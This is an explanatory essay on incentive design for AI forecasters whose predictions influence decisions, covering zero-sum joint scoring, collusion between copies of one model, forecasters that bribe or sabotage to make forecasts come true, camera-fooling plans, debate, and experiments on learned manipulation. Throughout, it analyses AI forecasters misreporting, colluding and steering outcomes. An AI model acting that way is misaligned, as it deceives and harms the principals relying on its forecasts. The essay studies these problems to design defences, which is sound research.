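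With two outcomes and quadratic scores, we can make the argument precise under the optimistic rule. Suppose A knows the truth and B's honest forecasts are never off by more than 0.02. B then understates the best action's chance of success by at most 0.02. For the principal to choose an action whose chance is more than 0.04 lower, A or B would have to overstate that action's chance by more than 0.02. B's errors are too small for that, and if A did it, A's forecast would be less accurate than B's and A would lose money. So A can't profit by steering the principal to an action more than 0.04 worse than the best.

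Averaging the forecasts does not give this protection. Suppose that in the standard example B correctly reports a 0.5 chance of success for action 1, but reports 0.26 for action 2, where the true chance is 0.25. A can report 0 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. The averages are then 0.25 and 0.255, so the principal takes action 2. By misreporting, A halves the chance of success to beat B by 0.0001 in expected squared error.

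This lie is risky, however. If B had reported 0.52 for action 1, the principal would have taken action 1 and A would have lost about 0.25. A would need to be more than 99.9% sure that the lie would work. An ordinary forecaster could hardly be that sure of a rival's exact figures, which supports Hudson's stop-gap, but a very capable one might be, especially if its rival was a similar model whose reports it could work out.

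### Evidence that only one forecaster has

The forecasters may also be equally able but have different evidence. Each then learns something from the principal's choice, because the choice depends on what the others reported. A forecaster is scored only on its prediction for the action the principal takes, so for each action it does best to report what it would believe if it knew the principal had chosen that action.

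Suppose a hospital is choosing between drugs, which have a 65% chance of curing a patient, and an operation, which has a 50% chance before any tests. Two forecasters each run a private test. Each test is favourable with probability 2/3 if the operation would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail, and the tests' errors are independent.

| Test results | Chance that the operation succeeds | Better treatment |
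|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 80% | Operation |
| One of each | 50% | Drugs |
| Both unfavourable | 20% | Drugs |

A forecaster that has seen only its own test gives the operation a 67% chance after a favourable result and a 33% chance after an unfavourable one. If both forecasters report these beliefs and the hospital follows the optimistic rule, it operates whenever either test is favourable. When the results conflict, it follows the 67% forecast and chooses the operation, which has a 50% chance, over drugs, which have a 65% chance.

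The forecasters also have reasons to misreport their beliefs. Suppose A's test is unfavourable. The hospital will operate only if B's test was favourable, and in that case the true chance is 50%. A therefore scores better by reporting 50% than by reporting the 33% it believes. When the hospital operates, A's squared error is then 0.028 lower than B's on average.

This penalises a forecaster for reporting good news. If a forecaster whose test was favourable reports 67%, the hospital always operates. In 4/9 of these cases the other test was unfavourable, and the other forecaster wins by reporting 50%. In the remaining cases the two tie. The forecaster with good news therefore loses 0.012 on average, but would lose only about 0.003 if it reported just under 65%.

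If both forecasters hold back in this way, the hospital never operates. This is the wrong choice when both tests are favourable, which happens 28% of the time, because the operation then has an 80% chance of success. The reports are still an equilibrium, because a forecaster that reported 67% while the other held back would expect to lose about 0.010.

Decision markets have a related problem. Hanson calls governing by such markets futarchy, and *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* gives a hypothetical example in which Tesla's board opens two markets on the company's future share price. Bets in the first market are cancelled unless the board fires Elon Musk, and bets in the second are cancelled unless he stays. A trader in the first market has to consider why the board would fire him. If the board would do so only after discovering something terrible about the company, the price in that market will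 be low even if firing him would help.

Hanson calls this "decision selection bias" in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. It arises when information that influences the decision comes out after traders set prices. Under the joint rule, that information is the other forecasters' reports. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scoring rule and a decision rule that together would make forecasters with private information report honestly, and now doubts that any combination can.

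### Whether repeated forecasts would converge

If the forecasters could see one another's reports and revise their own before the principal decided, they might learn nothing new from the principal's choice. Hudson conjectures that, under some joint scoring rule and decision rule, forecasters who share a prior and receive private evidence would repeatedly publish forecasts until they agreed, and that their final forecast would make the best use of all their evidence.

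Hudson compares this to Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that two people with the same prior must have the same probability if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. In the hospital example, honest forecasters would agree quickly. If both had favourable tests, the first would announce 67%. The second would infer the first's test result, combine it with its own and announce 80%. The first would then infer the second's result and also announce 80%.

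Agreement doesn't guarantee that the forecasters have pooled their evidence. Suppose a treatment works if and only if two blood markers match, the markers are independent and equally likely to be high or low, and each forecaster sees one of them. Both will announce 50%, learn nothing from each other and go on announcing 50%, although they could tell whether the treatment will work if they shared what they saw.

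The forecasters may also lie in the early rounds. Suppose both hospital tests are favourable and the principal scores only the final forecasts. In the first round, A announces 33%, as if its test had been unfavourable. If B believes this, B's final forecast is 50%. A has learned of B's favourable test from B's honest first announcement, so A's final forecast is 80%, and A wins by 0.09. B could protect itself by ignoring A's early forecasts, but then the two would not pool their evidence. Hudson identifies this early deception as the main difficulty in settling the conjecture.

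In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) studied a similar problem in markets where a few large traders each hold part of the relevant information and know that their trades move the price. In one of his models, traders earn money by improving a public forecast, as they do in a decision market. Earlier work had found that traders in such markets sometimes gain by bluffing. Ostrovsky proved that for a broad class of securities, the price still approaches the value that the traders would calculate if they pooled their information. This holds in every equilibrium, including those in which traders bluff.

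He calls these securities separable. Roughly, a security is separable if, whatever uncertain beliefs the traders share, at least one of them might see evidence that changes its estimate of the security's value. A security that pays out if the two blood markers match isn't separable, because when every combination of markers is equally likely, neither trader's evidence changes its estimate. For any security that isn't separable, some prior beliefs allow an equilibrium in which the traders never pool what they know.

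Ostrovsky's theorem doesn't settle Hudson's conjecture. In Ostrovsky's market, the security's true value is always revealed, and the market scores every forecast against it. A principal learns only what happened under the action it took, so a false forecast can still go untested if it leads the principal to reject an action. Ostrovsky's market also has an automated market maker that loses money on average, and he notes that no one would trade without some such source of profit. The zero-sum joint rule has no subsidy, so a forecaster that reveals useful evidence gives its rival a chance to catch up and receives nothing in return.

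If the market in his model pays much less for later revisions than for earlier ones, traders reveal their beliefs almost truthfully from the start. A principal might get a similar effect by putting most of the weight on early forecasts, although in Hudson's setting the rule would have to work without the subsidy.

Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, in theory and in an experiment with prediction markets, that Ostrovsky's result can fail when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike relying on them. Even separable securities may then fail to pool information, and the market maker's opening price, which contains no information, can affect how much the traders learn. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that a small change in what the traders know can also make a separable security non-separable. They show that if traders can buy more evidence in every period, nearly all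 securities come to pool information as that evidence gets cheaper, whatever the traders knew at first. This suggests that a principal would be more likely to get the right answer from forecasters that can easily gather more evidence than from forecasters limited to the evidence they started with.

How to use such forecasts for decisions remains an open problem. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) says that making real decisions with something like a prediction market "generally appears to be a hard problem". In the published paper, Hudson leaves unequal information to future work and suggests studying how forecasters' regret changes as they learn what the others know. Hudson expects any solution to be a proof that the existing zero-sum rule is enough, but thinks there is a decent chance that no solution exists.

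In the meantime, a principal whose forecasters have different beliefs can still divide the work between an adviser rewarded according to results and a second forecaster that predicts the outcome. Showing the adviser's reasoning to the second forecaster also pools some of their knowledge. If the second forecaster reported before the adviser, it would have a reason to mislead the adviser into recommending something predictable.

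### Two copies of one model

Hudson suggests avoiding the problem by using copies of the same model, which have the same knowledge. Copies are also cheap, whereas training a second model from scratch would roughly double the cost.

But identical copies that receive the same question give the same answer. Their scores are equal, so each receives zero whatever they report. Suppose that in the standard example the principal follows the optimistic rule, and both copies plan to report 0.20 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. One copy considers changing its report for action 1.

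| Report for action 1 | Payment if the twin still reports 0.20 | Payment if the twin makes the same change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.203 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.223 | 0 |

A copy that treats its twin's report as fixed does best by telling the truth. The twin reasons the same way, so both report 0.50 and neither receives the 0.223 it was trying to win. If a copy instead expects its twin to match every change, only the last column applies, and the joint rule gives it no incentive to choose one report over another.

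The design therefore needs a forecaster that follows causal decision theory. This theory evaluates each option by what choosing it would cause, and holds fixed everything the choice can't affect. One copy's report doesn't cause the other's, even though the two will be the same, so a copy that follows the theory uses the middle column.

Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system reasons this way, or keeps doing so. Hudson describes this as an open problem that matters for many approaches to alignment. Some arguments might also lead a capable system to reason differently. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that two standard formulations of decision theory can't describe an ideal decision procedure for AI systems to approximate. They explore alternatives, including policy selection, in which an agent chooses a general rule for how to act. If a copy chose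 a rule knowing that its twin would follow the same one, it would be choosing both its own report and its twin's.

Making the copies slightly different doesn't restore the incentive to report honestly. One suggestion is to alter each copy's input at random, for example by changing 10 of the 1,000 film ratings that a model uses to predict a viewer's taste. The copies' reports would then differ, and one would sometimes beat the other. But two copies that follow the same rule and receive inputs altered by the same random process have the same expected payment. Since their payments add up to zero, each expects zero before it sees its input, however dishonest the rule. Random changes also give the copies slightly different knowledge, which a forecaster could try to exploit if it anticipated the differences. Hudson considers such differences less worrying within a single model, partly because of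 an experiment that produced two different forecasts using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

Copies could also collude more easily than separate forecasters, which need some way to enforce a shared lie. Copies that expect to act alike don't need to communicate or enforce anything, because neither believes it can tell the truth while the other lies. Multiplying all the payments by ten wouldn't deter them, because copies that give the same report are each paid zero. Any preference about the world, however weak, would then be enough to decide what they reported.

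Many safety proposals set AI systems against each other, and similar behavior is a drawback there because the systems may cooperate. But the joint scoring rule requires forecasters with similar knowledge. It also requires each to act as if the other's report were independent of its own, which is less plausible the more alike they are.

Training could discourage collusion. If the training software treats the twin's score as a constant when it updates a copy, it rewards the copy for moving towards the truth, as in the middle column. A shared lie would then tend to disappear during training, if it affected the forecasts often enough to be corrected. But the software's assumption doesn't determine how the trained system will reason about its twin. A system that had learned to reason about its own situation might report honestly throughout training and collude later, on a question where it cared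 about the outcome.

### Paired traders in a logical inductor

The idea of using copies also came up in connection with logical inductors. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about long computations it hasn't finished, and improves these probabilities over time. It works like a market in which simple programs called traders bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities.

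These prices can mislead an agent that uses them to make decisions, just as they can mislead a principal. Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10 and takes whichever option the market values more. A trader with most of the market's money prices the $5 correctly and bets that taking the $10 would be worth nothing. The agent takes the $5, and the market refunds every bet about the $10. The trader loses nothing and can do the same next time. *Futarchy Fix* calls this "the futarchy exploit" and describes the same trick in a market for choosing policies.

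In a forum discussion of the joint rule, a reader asked whether one could duplicate each trader in a logical inductor and make the two copies' bets against each other zero-sum. Hudson thought this could work with minor changes to the formalism. A logical inductor is already roughly zero-sum overall, because its traders compete for a limited pool of money. But the traders have different knowledge, so the richest trader with a given piece of knowledge can still profit by steering the agent towards predictable results. Pairing that trader with an equally well-informed copy would remove the profit.

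The reader also pointed out problems that pairing would not solve. A trader might want a particular outcome for other reasons. The prices for rejected actions would still date from when the market was less sure what the agent would do, and nothing would correct them afterwards. The traders would also need restrictions to stop them cooperating or giving up money now for influence later.

Pairing alone wouldn't stop the trader in the $10 example. Its copy would run the same program and make the same false bet, so neither would win anything from the other. A different trader could offer the correct price for the $10, but it might be too poor to move the market, which weights bets by wealth. If the agent followed the optimistic rule and believed the most favourable bet however poor the trader, it would take the $10. But it would also believe each absurdly hopeful trader until that trader had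 lost its money.

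## Influence that does not pass through the listed actions

Hudson's proofs assume that forecasters can affect the outcome only through the principal's choice from the list of actions. The assumption fails if the list leaves out something the forecast influences, or if a forecaster can act on the world directly. Even forecasters with identical beliefs may then have reason to mislead the principal.

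### Lists that are too coarse

Hudson gives the example of a diner who lists the nearby restaurants but not what to order at each one. A forecast that she won't enjoy a restaurant may lead her to order something cheap there, which makes the forecast come true.

Suppose she enjoys a café's special 80% of the time and its cheap sandwich 40% of the time. At the noodle bar she always has the noodles, which she enjoys 30% of the time. She asks two forecasters about each restaurant, averages their answers and goes where the average is higher. At the café, she pays for the special only if the average forecast for the café was at least 75%.

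If both forecasters report 80% for the café, she orders the special and both are right. But either one can gain by switching to 40%. The average falls to 60%, so she still goes to the café but orders the sandwich. The 40% forecast is now correct and beats the other by 0.16 in expected squared error. Once both report 40%, neither can get her to order the special by changing its own report, because even 100% would raise the average only to 70%. Averaging two forecasts works under the joint rule when the list of actions is complete, but it fails here because the list doesn't cover the diner's second decision, which dish to order.

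She could list every dish at every restaurant, and then every drink and every table. Any division of the actions reduces a forecast's influence, which Hudson would like to be as small as possible. But twenty yes-or-no details give more than a million possible actions, and nobody could read that many forecasts.

### Searching a long list by halves

Hudson's answer is to search the list by repeated halving:

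1. Split the remaining actions into two halves.
2. Ask every forecaster what outcome to expect if the search continues in each half.
3. Keep the half with the better forecast, according to the decision rule.
4. Repeat until one action is left, and take it.

When the outcome is known, the principal uses the joint rule to score the forecasts for every half it kept. The number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, so 1,024 actions need ten comparisons and a million need about twenty. The halves can follow natural categories that get more specific at each step. For example, the diner might choose the cuisine, then the restaurant, then the dish.

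Earlier forecasts can affect later ones in this procedure, so Hudson has to show that the forecasters still have reason to be honest. He works backwards from the last comparison. Suppose the noodle bar also serves a soup that the diner enjoys 20% of the time, which makes four meals. The diner first chooses a restaurant and then, with new forecasts, a dish. The last comparison is between two fully described meals, so the main theorem applies. The diner takes the better one, and every forecaster expects a payment of zero for that round.

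Everyone can therefore work out in advance that choosing the café leads to the special and an 80% chance of enjoyment. A first-round forecast of 40% for the café is no longer self-fulfilling, because her order now depends on the second round. If both forecasters gave that forecast, either could gain 0.16 by reporting 80% instead. Neither has a reason to steer her towards one restaurant for later payments, because each expects zero from the second round at both. The first round is then like a choice between two listed actions, and the same reasoning applies to any number of rounds.

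This is why Hudson sets the joint rule's optional extra payment to zero. If that payment depended on rivals' reports in later rounds, a forecaster could steer the search towards the half where it expected a larger payment.

Small errors can add up over a long search. If no forecast is off by more than 0.02, a principal using the optimistic rule loses at most 0.04 in probability of success in each comparison. In the worst case, ten comparisons could leave it with an action whose probability of success is 0.40 lower than the best one's, whereas comparing all 1,024 actions at once would limit the loss to 0.04. Errors would rarely combine this badly, and a principal could reduce the risk by repeating the search with different halves. The forecasters must also predict how the rest of the search will go, including how the principal will judge later forecasts.

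### Reaching the answer in one comparison

Hudson also proves that a principal can find the best action with a single comparison. The principal first asks a separate forecaster which action the principal will take, and scores this forecast with an ordinary scoring rule instead of against a rival's forecast. The principal then splits the list of actions into the predicted action and all the others, and asks the competing forecasters to compare the two.

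Suppose the separate forecaster names the sandwich. The competing forecasters give it a 40% chance and "everything else" an 80% chance, because a search of the other meals would find the special. The diner rejects the sandwich, so the forecast of her choice is wrong. If the forecaster names the special instead, the competing forecasters give it 80% and "everything else" 40%. She accepts, and the forecast is right. The diner accepts only the best action, so naming it earns the forecaster the highest score.

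The shortcut works only if the diner would do the long search when "everything else" looks better. If the forecasters know that she would give up and have the noodles instead, their honest forecast for "everything else" is 30%, and she accepts the sandwich.

The separate forecaster also has more influence than the proof suggests when the competing forecasts contain small errors. With errors of up to 0.02, any action within 0.04 of the best might pass the comparison. A list of a million detailed actions probably contains many such actions, and they may differ in ways the principal would care about if it noticed them. The separate forecaster gets the same score for naming any action the principal accepts, so even a slight preference could decide which one it names.

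Scoring this forecast with an ordinary rule also gives the forecaster a stake in the principal's choice. Suppose it isn't sure of the diner's taste and gives a 70% chance that she will choose the special. Under the quadratic rule, it receives 0.82 if she does and 0.02 if she doesn't. If the same system also took part in the comparison, it would accept a loss of up to 0.80 in that task to make her choose the special. The principal would need to use a different system for each task.

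### Forecasters that can act

A reader raised a harder case with Hudson. If everyone else expects Bob to win an election, a forecaster could forecast that Alice will win and bribe Bob to drop out.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening if nobody interferes, and the rival reports 0.9. The table compares a forecaster's score under the joint rule with logarithmic scores to its score under an ordinary logarithmic rule.

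| Forecaster's report | What it does | Expected joint payment | Expected ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Nothing | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 | Makes the event happen | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | Prevents the event | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | Nothing | −3.82 | −4.15 |

A forecaster that can force either outcome gains equally from both under an ordinary score, but under the joint rule it gains over twenty times as much by forcing the outcome that its rival considers unlikely. The joint rule removes the reward for making the world predictable, but it rewards a forecaster for causing something that only it expects. Even modest interference is rewarded. A forecaster that secretly lowers the chance from 90% to 80% and reports 80% gains 0.044 on average.

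A rival that suspects interference can't fully protect itself. If it doesn't know which outcome the forecaster will force, its safest report is 0.5, and the forecaster still gains 0.68 by forcing either outcome. The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but here those probabilities depend on one forecaster's secret plan.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study this problem in prediction markets. They point out that a market on terrorist attacks may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released may encourage sabotage. They call a payment rule principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that harm the principal, and they describe all the proper scoring rules with this property.

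*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) explains that a principal-aligned rule requires the designer to say which outcomes are better. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster must never earn more from the worse outcome than from the better one, whatever it reported. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule meets this condition. If the forecaster reports probability p for the better outcome, the rule pays 2p − p² when that outcome occurs and −p² when it doesn't, a difference of 2p, which is never negative.

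Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism may have to pay on the order of n times as much as one that is not principal-aligned. For example, under the asymmetric rule, if ten forecasters each honestly report a 0.8 chance of success and each receives the full payment, the principal pays 6.4 on average. A market that starts at 0 and pays only for improvements on the previous forecast costs 0.64. But a trader who lowers that market's forecast from 0.8 to 0.3 earns money if the project fails, and so has a reason to sabotage it.

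The joint rule has the same weakness. For a yes-or-no event with two forecasters, the first one's stake in the outcome is

G′(p₁) − G′(p₂)

where G is the convex function behind the scoring rule. If they agree, neither has a stake, which is an improvement on the lone forecaster, whose stake is G′(p). If they disagree, one of them gains from whichever outcome the principal would like to avoid. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, where experts own shares in the principal's project, no expert may profit from its failure, so the principal can't let them bet against it. A zero-sum rule can't meet this condition, because whatever one forecaster loses when the project fails, the others gain.

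According to *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023), research on forecasters who can influence events doesn't model a principal who also has a decision to make. Research on forecasters who steer decisions mostly leaves out those who can also influence events directly. There is no established rule for a principal whose forecasters can do both.

A forecaster may lose more than it gains by interfering, however. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who choose each week how hard to work on a project while betting on whether it will succeed. Both slack if hard work leaves them worse off on balance, and both work hard if it leaves them better off. In either case they report honestly and work as they would have without the market, provided that the loss or gain is within a certain range. Only when hard work leaves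 them neither better nor worse off might the bets change how hard they work and lead them to misreport.

For the forecaster in the table, the expected cost of interfering would have to exceed 2.29 to deter it. If the principal detected interference half the time, it would need a fine of about 4.6, and the forecaster would have to care about the fine as much as about its score. The quadratic rule limits the gain from interfering, but under the logarithmic rule the gain rises to about 6.9 when a rival reports 0.999. Reducing all the payments would reduce the gain, but larger payments are a way to deter a forecaster with its own preferences from lying about the actions, so changing the size of the payments can't solve both problems.

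Hudson replied to the reader that, by default, a predictive model's only possible action is to make a prediction. This is a good answer for a system that can only receive questions and return probabilities. However, a forecaster will often be more accurate if it can search the web, run programs or write to experts, and each of these is also an action. AI agents have also exploited flaws in their test environments, so a developer shouldn't assume that a system can only do what its designers intended.

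A principal could let forecasters use tools only before they report, and show each one a full record of what the others did. If one of them had already prevented the event, its rivals would see this and also report that the event won't happen, so none of them would gain. The forecasters would then have to go without tools until the outcome was known. That is practical for a question about next week, but a ten-year forecast would leave them a long time to interfere.

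### Forecasters that care about later scores

The main theorem covers one decision and assumes that each forecaster wants only the highest score for that decision. A forecaster that also cares about later scores may accept a lower score now.

In the standard example, a forecaster loses about 0.131 by exaggerating its forecast for action 2 so that the principal takes it. Suppose action 2 would also give that forecaster sole access to records that let it beat its rival by 0.01 in each of the next 100 decisions. These later gains add up to 1, so the forecaster lies. It would still lie if it valued future scores at only a seventh of present ones, but it would be honest if it valued only the present score.

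Researchers have found the same problem in prediction markets. Proper scoring rules make honesty the best policy for myopic forecasters, which consider only their current payment. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) argues that the rules often lead other forecasters to reticence or deception. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) notes that a trader may misreport to mislead other traders and take advantage of them later. Under the joint rule, a forecaster with a better method might hide it during minor decisions so that its rival couldn't copy it before an important one.

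The search by halves also pays forecasters over several rounds, but they don't need to ignore the later ones. Their expected payment in each round is zero whichever half the principal keeps, so looking ahead doesn't change what they should report. The same would hold for a series of separate decisions if the forecasters always stayed equally well informed and the principal always kept using them. In practice, a decision can change what each forecaster knows, which systems the principal uses next, and how much power they have.

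Hudson compares the joint rule to a kind of myopia within a single decision, because the rule rewards a forecaster for doing well in its present situation but not for changing that situation. Myopia about later decisions would have to come from the forecaster itself, and even that wouldn't prevent all interference. A forecaster that cares only about its score for today's question can still gain by bribing Bob, even if the principal won't pay the forecaster until after the election.

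### Honest forecasts of misleading observations

The principal can score a forecast only against what it observes, and observations can be misleading. For example, a museum choosing between two security plans for a painting might be able to check the result only through its cameras.

| | Chance that the cameras show the painting in place after a year | Chance that the painting is really there |
|---|---|---|
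| Plan 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Plan 2 | 99% | 40% |

Under plan 2, a thief will probably replace the painting with a copy good enough to fool the cameras. Two honest forecasters both report a 90% chance that the cameras will show the painting under plan 1 and a 99% chance under plan 2, so the museum chooses plan 2. The theorem holds, because the forecasts are accurate about what the museum will observe and the museum chose the plan with the best observed outcome. If one forecaster instead reported the 40% chance that the real painting will still be there under plan 2, it would score 0.86 lower on average under the logarithmic rule, because the museum scores forecasts against the camera images.

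The museum chooses plan 2 because the pictures look better, not because either forecaster wants to deceive it. Searching more thoroughly for the best action makes such mistakes more likely. If one plan in 100,000 fools the cameras, a list of ten plans will almost certainly not include one, but a list of a million will include about ten. The museum will choose one of these if its expected pictures look better than those from every plan that doesn't fool the cameras.

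The museum could add an inspection by an expert and ask the forecaster what the expert will report. This helps if the expert can recognise the copy, but a sufficiently capable thief could fool the expert too. A forecaster may know that the picture will show a copy even when none of the museum's checks would reveal it. Getting an AI system to report such knowledge is called eliciting latent knowledge, an open problem studied mainly by the Alignment Research Center. A solution would give the principal an accurate explanation of why it will see what the forecaster predicts.

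Hudson treats this as largely separate from the problem of forecasts that influence outcomes. A forecaster can predict misleading pictures that it did not cause, and it can manipulate an outcome that everyone sees clearly. Hudson suspects that explaining the forecasts of a system that isn't trying to deceive anyone may be easier than explaining forecasts in general. If so, removing the incentive to manipulate would help indirectly, but the joint rule is not by itself a reason to trust the cameras.

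### Reading a very large forecast

Even when the observations are trustworthy, the principal may be unable to compare complete forecasts. Hudson notes that people begin to have trouble with distributions over ten or more outcomes, and a useful forecast of a large decision could cover millions.

Hudson has sketched a solution based on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The debaters take turns grouping outcomes that have something in common, and the principal sees the total probability of each group. In the earlier choice between two operations, one debater might divide the outcomes into survival and death. The chance of survival is 80% with operation A and 90% with operation B, so the doctors prefer B. The other debater then splits survival into full recovery (70% with A, 20% with B) and severe disability (10% with A, 70% with B), and the doctors now prefer A. If no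 further split would change their minds, the debate can stop at three groups.

Ideally, the first debater would propose the smallest number of groups for which no further split changes the decision. In another version, an adversary would look for a further split of the groups. This borrows from a proposal called market making, in which an adversary looks for text that would change a person's judgement.

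This debate should be easier to judge than an ordinary one, because the forecast fixes the probability of every group. Debaters can't invent numbers, so the principal doesn't have to reject a long series of false claims and only has to worry about debaters revealing the truth selectively. Hudson thinks the forecasters and the systems that interpret their forecasts should probably be separate models, so that the aims of one task don't affect the other.

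A debater can still mislead by choosing which true statements to present. For example, a debater could split a small risk of death into twenty vividly described causes, which might frighten the doctors away from the better operation even though the total risk hadn't changed. The other debater could merge the causes again, but the doctors would have seen both descriptions and might not know which of their reactions to trust. Grouping outcomes also can't add information to the forecast. If the museum's forecast covers only camera images, no way of grouping them will distinguish the painting from a perfect copy.

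## What training produces: learned influence and the joint-scoring experiments

The problems with scoring rules arise when a forecaster looks for the report with the highest expected score. Ordinary training doesn't directly produce such a forecaster, because it treats outcomes as given. No gradient rewards the network for changing them, and Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that its forecasts move towards fixed points. A principal might therefore doubt that a trained predictor would ever steer events.

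### Four ways a predictor could learn to steer

Hudson lists four ways it could happen. In one, the model searches over possible forecasts, either because its developers built it to or because it learned to during training. In the crowdfunding case, such a model would publish 0.9 instead of the honest 0.8. Hudson considers this the most likely and most dangerous possibility, and designed the joint rule mainly for it.

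Selection between models can also reward influence. Suppose a company tries out two crowdfunding models, each on a separate set of 100 campaigns. One honestly reports 0.8, while the other happens to report 0.9 and so raises each campaign's chance of success to 0.82. The exaggerating model has a lower expected error, but the difference is small compared with the luck involved in 100 campaigns, so it will have the better record only about 56% of the time. Selection works much faster when forecasts have more influence. In the earlier example, where a false report of 0 made a likely event very unlikely, 100 forecasts would almost always be enough to favour the false report. Customers who move to the forecaster with the best record have the same effect, which is why Hudson counts economic competition as a form of selection.

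A model trained on historical data could also behave differently in live use. Suppose one network has learned to report accurate probabilities and another to report whatever will score best. On past events, they give the same answers, because neither can change what happened. They differ only once people act on their forecasts, when the first reports 0.8 for the campaign and the second 0.9.

The same difficulty applies to language models trained by reinforcement learning to forecast real events. This method rewards anything that raises the model's score, which in principle could include steering. But if the training questions concern events that have already happened, or if nobody acts on the answers, the model cannot raise its score by steering. A good record on such questions is therefore no evidence that the model will stay honest when people read its forecasts. To test that, developers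 would need questions about outcomes that the forecasts could influence, such as whether a small company's share price will rise after the model publishes its forecast.

The last of Hudson's four possibilities is that developers build powerful models by some method other than gradient updates. An evolutionary search, for example, keeps whichever forecasters scored best, and their scores include anything they gained through influence. Blocking a gradient wouldn't help because the search doesn't use one. Hudson doesn't estimate how likely any of the four is.

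### An experiment on selection

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how selection affects small learning systems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. They call an incentive to cause such a change hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

In the first test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, and its loss is the squared error. Its best forecast for the current round is 0 for both. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round, and so predictable. Forecasting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error in the next round.

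The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the agent 0.5 more reward in the current round, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and his colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. They count cooperation as a failure because the agent gives up current reward to improve its future situation.

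With ordinary training, the systems passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma. When the population was large and selection was frequent, the systems often failed, although the measure of performance hadn't changed.

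Selection can have this effect because it is based on learners' performance over a longer period than a single training step. But some systems failed even when selection took place after every step and used only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so its current reward is higher and selection keeps it.

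Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, produced a similar effect without any selection. This happened even though it was set to ignore future rewards. Since agents tend to repeat their moves, the estimate for cooperating includes some of the benefit of having cooperated before. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This result depended on starting the agent with a previous move of "cooperate" and one artificial memory of defecting. Without these, the agent always learned to defect.

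The Q-learning result is also relevant to the proposal to use two copies of one model as rivals. That design requires each copy to consider only the effects of its own report. An algorithm that learns from correlations between actions and rewards may not do this, even if its designers expect it to.

In a third experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service that predicts which type of article each user will click. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users return more often if they like the articles they see. The service can therefore improve its accuracy by making better predictions, by changing users' interests or by driving away users who are hard to predict. In 20 trials with populations of 20 learners, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps,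 usually only one type of user was left.

The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so some change would have happened without selection. At accuracies below 60%, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. It caused more only among the more accurate learners, which fits the idea that a system has to be fairly capable before it can exploit its influence.

Their remedy, called context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment more predictable, the benefit then goes to the next learner there, which competes with it for survival. Swapping reduced failures in the two simple tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with 10 learners and selection at every step the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping didn't work well in the news simulation.

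Context swapping, like the joint scoring rule, prevents a forecaster from being the only one to benefit from a more predictable world. In the company's trial of two crowdfunding models, each model had its own campaigns, so only the exaggerating model gained from making its campaigns easier to predict. If both had forecast the same campaigns, the honest model would have gained too. A company that must choose between models can therefore reduce the reward for influence by comparing them on the same outcomes, provided it judges them by the margin between their scores and not just by rank.

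It isn't clear how strongly selection affects large models. The two simple tests needed large populations and frequent selection, whereas a developer of a large model may compare only a few versions before release. But the experiments show that a developer can't rule out learned influence just by checking that the main training method ignores it.

### Honest predictions of manipulative text

A predictor may influence people even if it has learned no incentive to do so. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers asking a predictive model what would follow from a given observation. For example, its operators might ask what a web page from next year would say if it contained a full solution to AI alignment. The model may predict that the most likely author of such a page is another AI system. If it also predicts that this system would publish a false solution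 to manipulate readers, an accurate prediction will contain the manipulation. This can happen even if the model has no goal of manipulating anyone and isn't very capable itself. The paper compares the model to a human researcher whose advice would be unwise to trust because they are trying to say exactly what a hostile superintelligence would say.

This is more likely to matter as predictions improve, because impressive work is increasingly likely to have come from an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from an exceptional human player, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. In one small example, a GPT-3.5 model wrote an article about the future of AI and then named the author as "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because the model's later training may have taught it to describe itself as an AI, and it gave different outputs when the researchers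 tried again.

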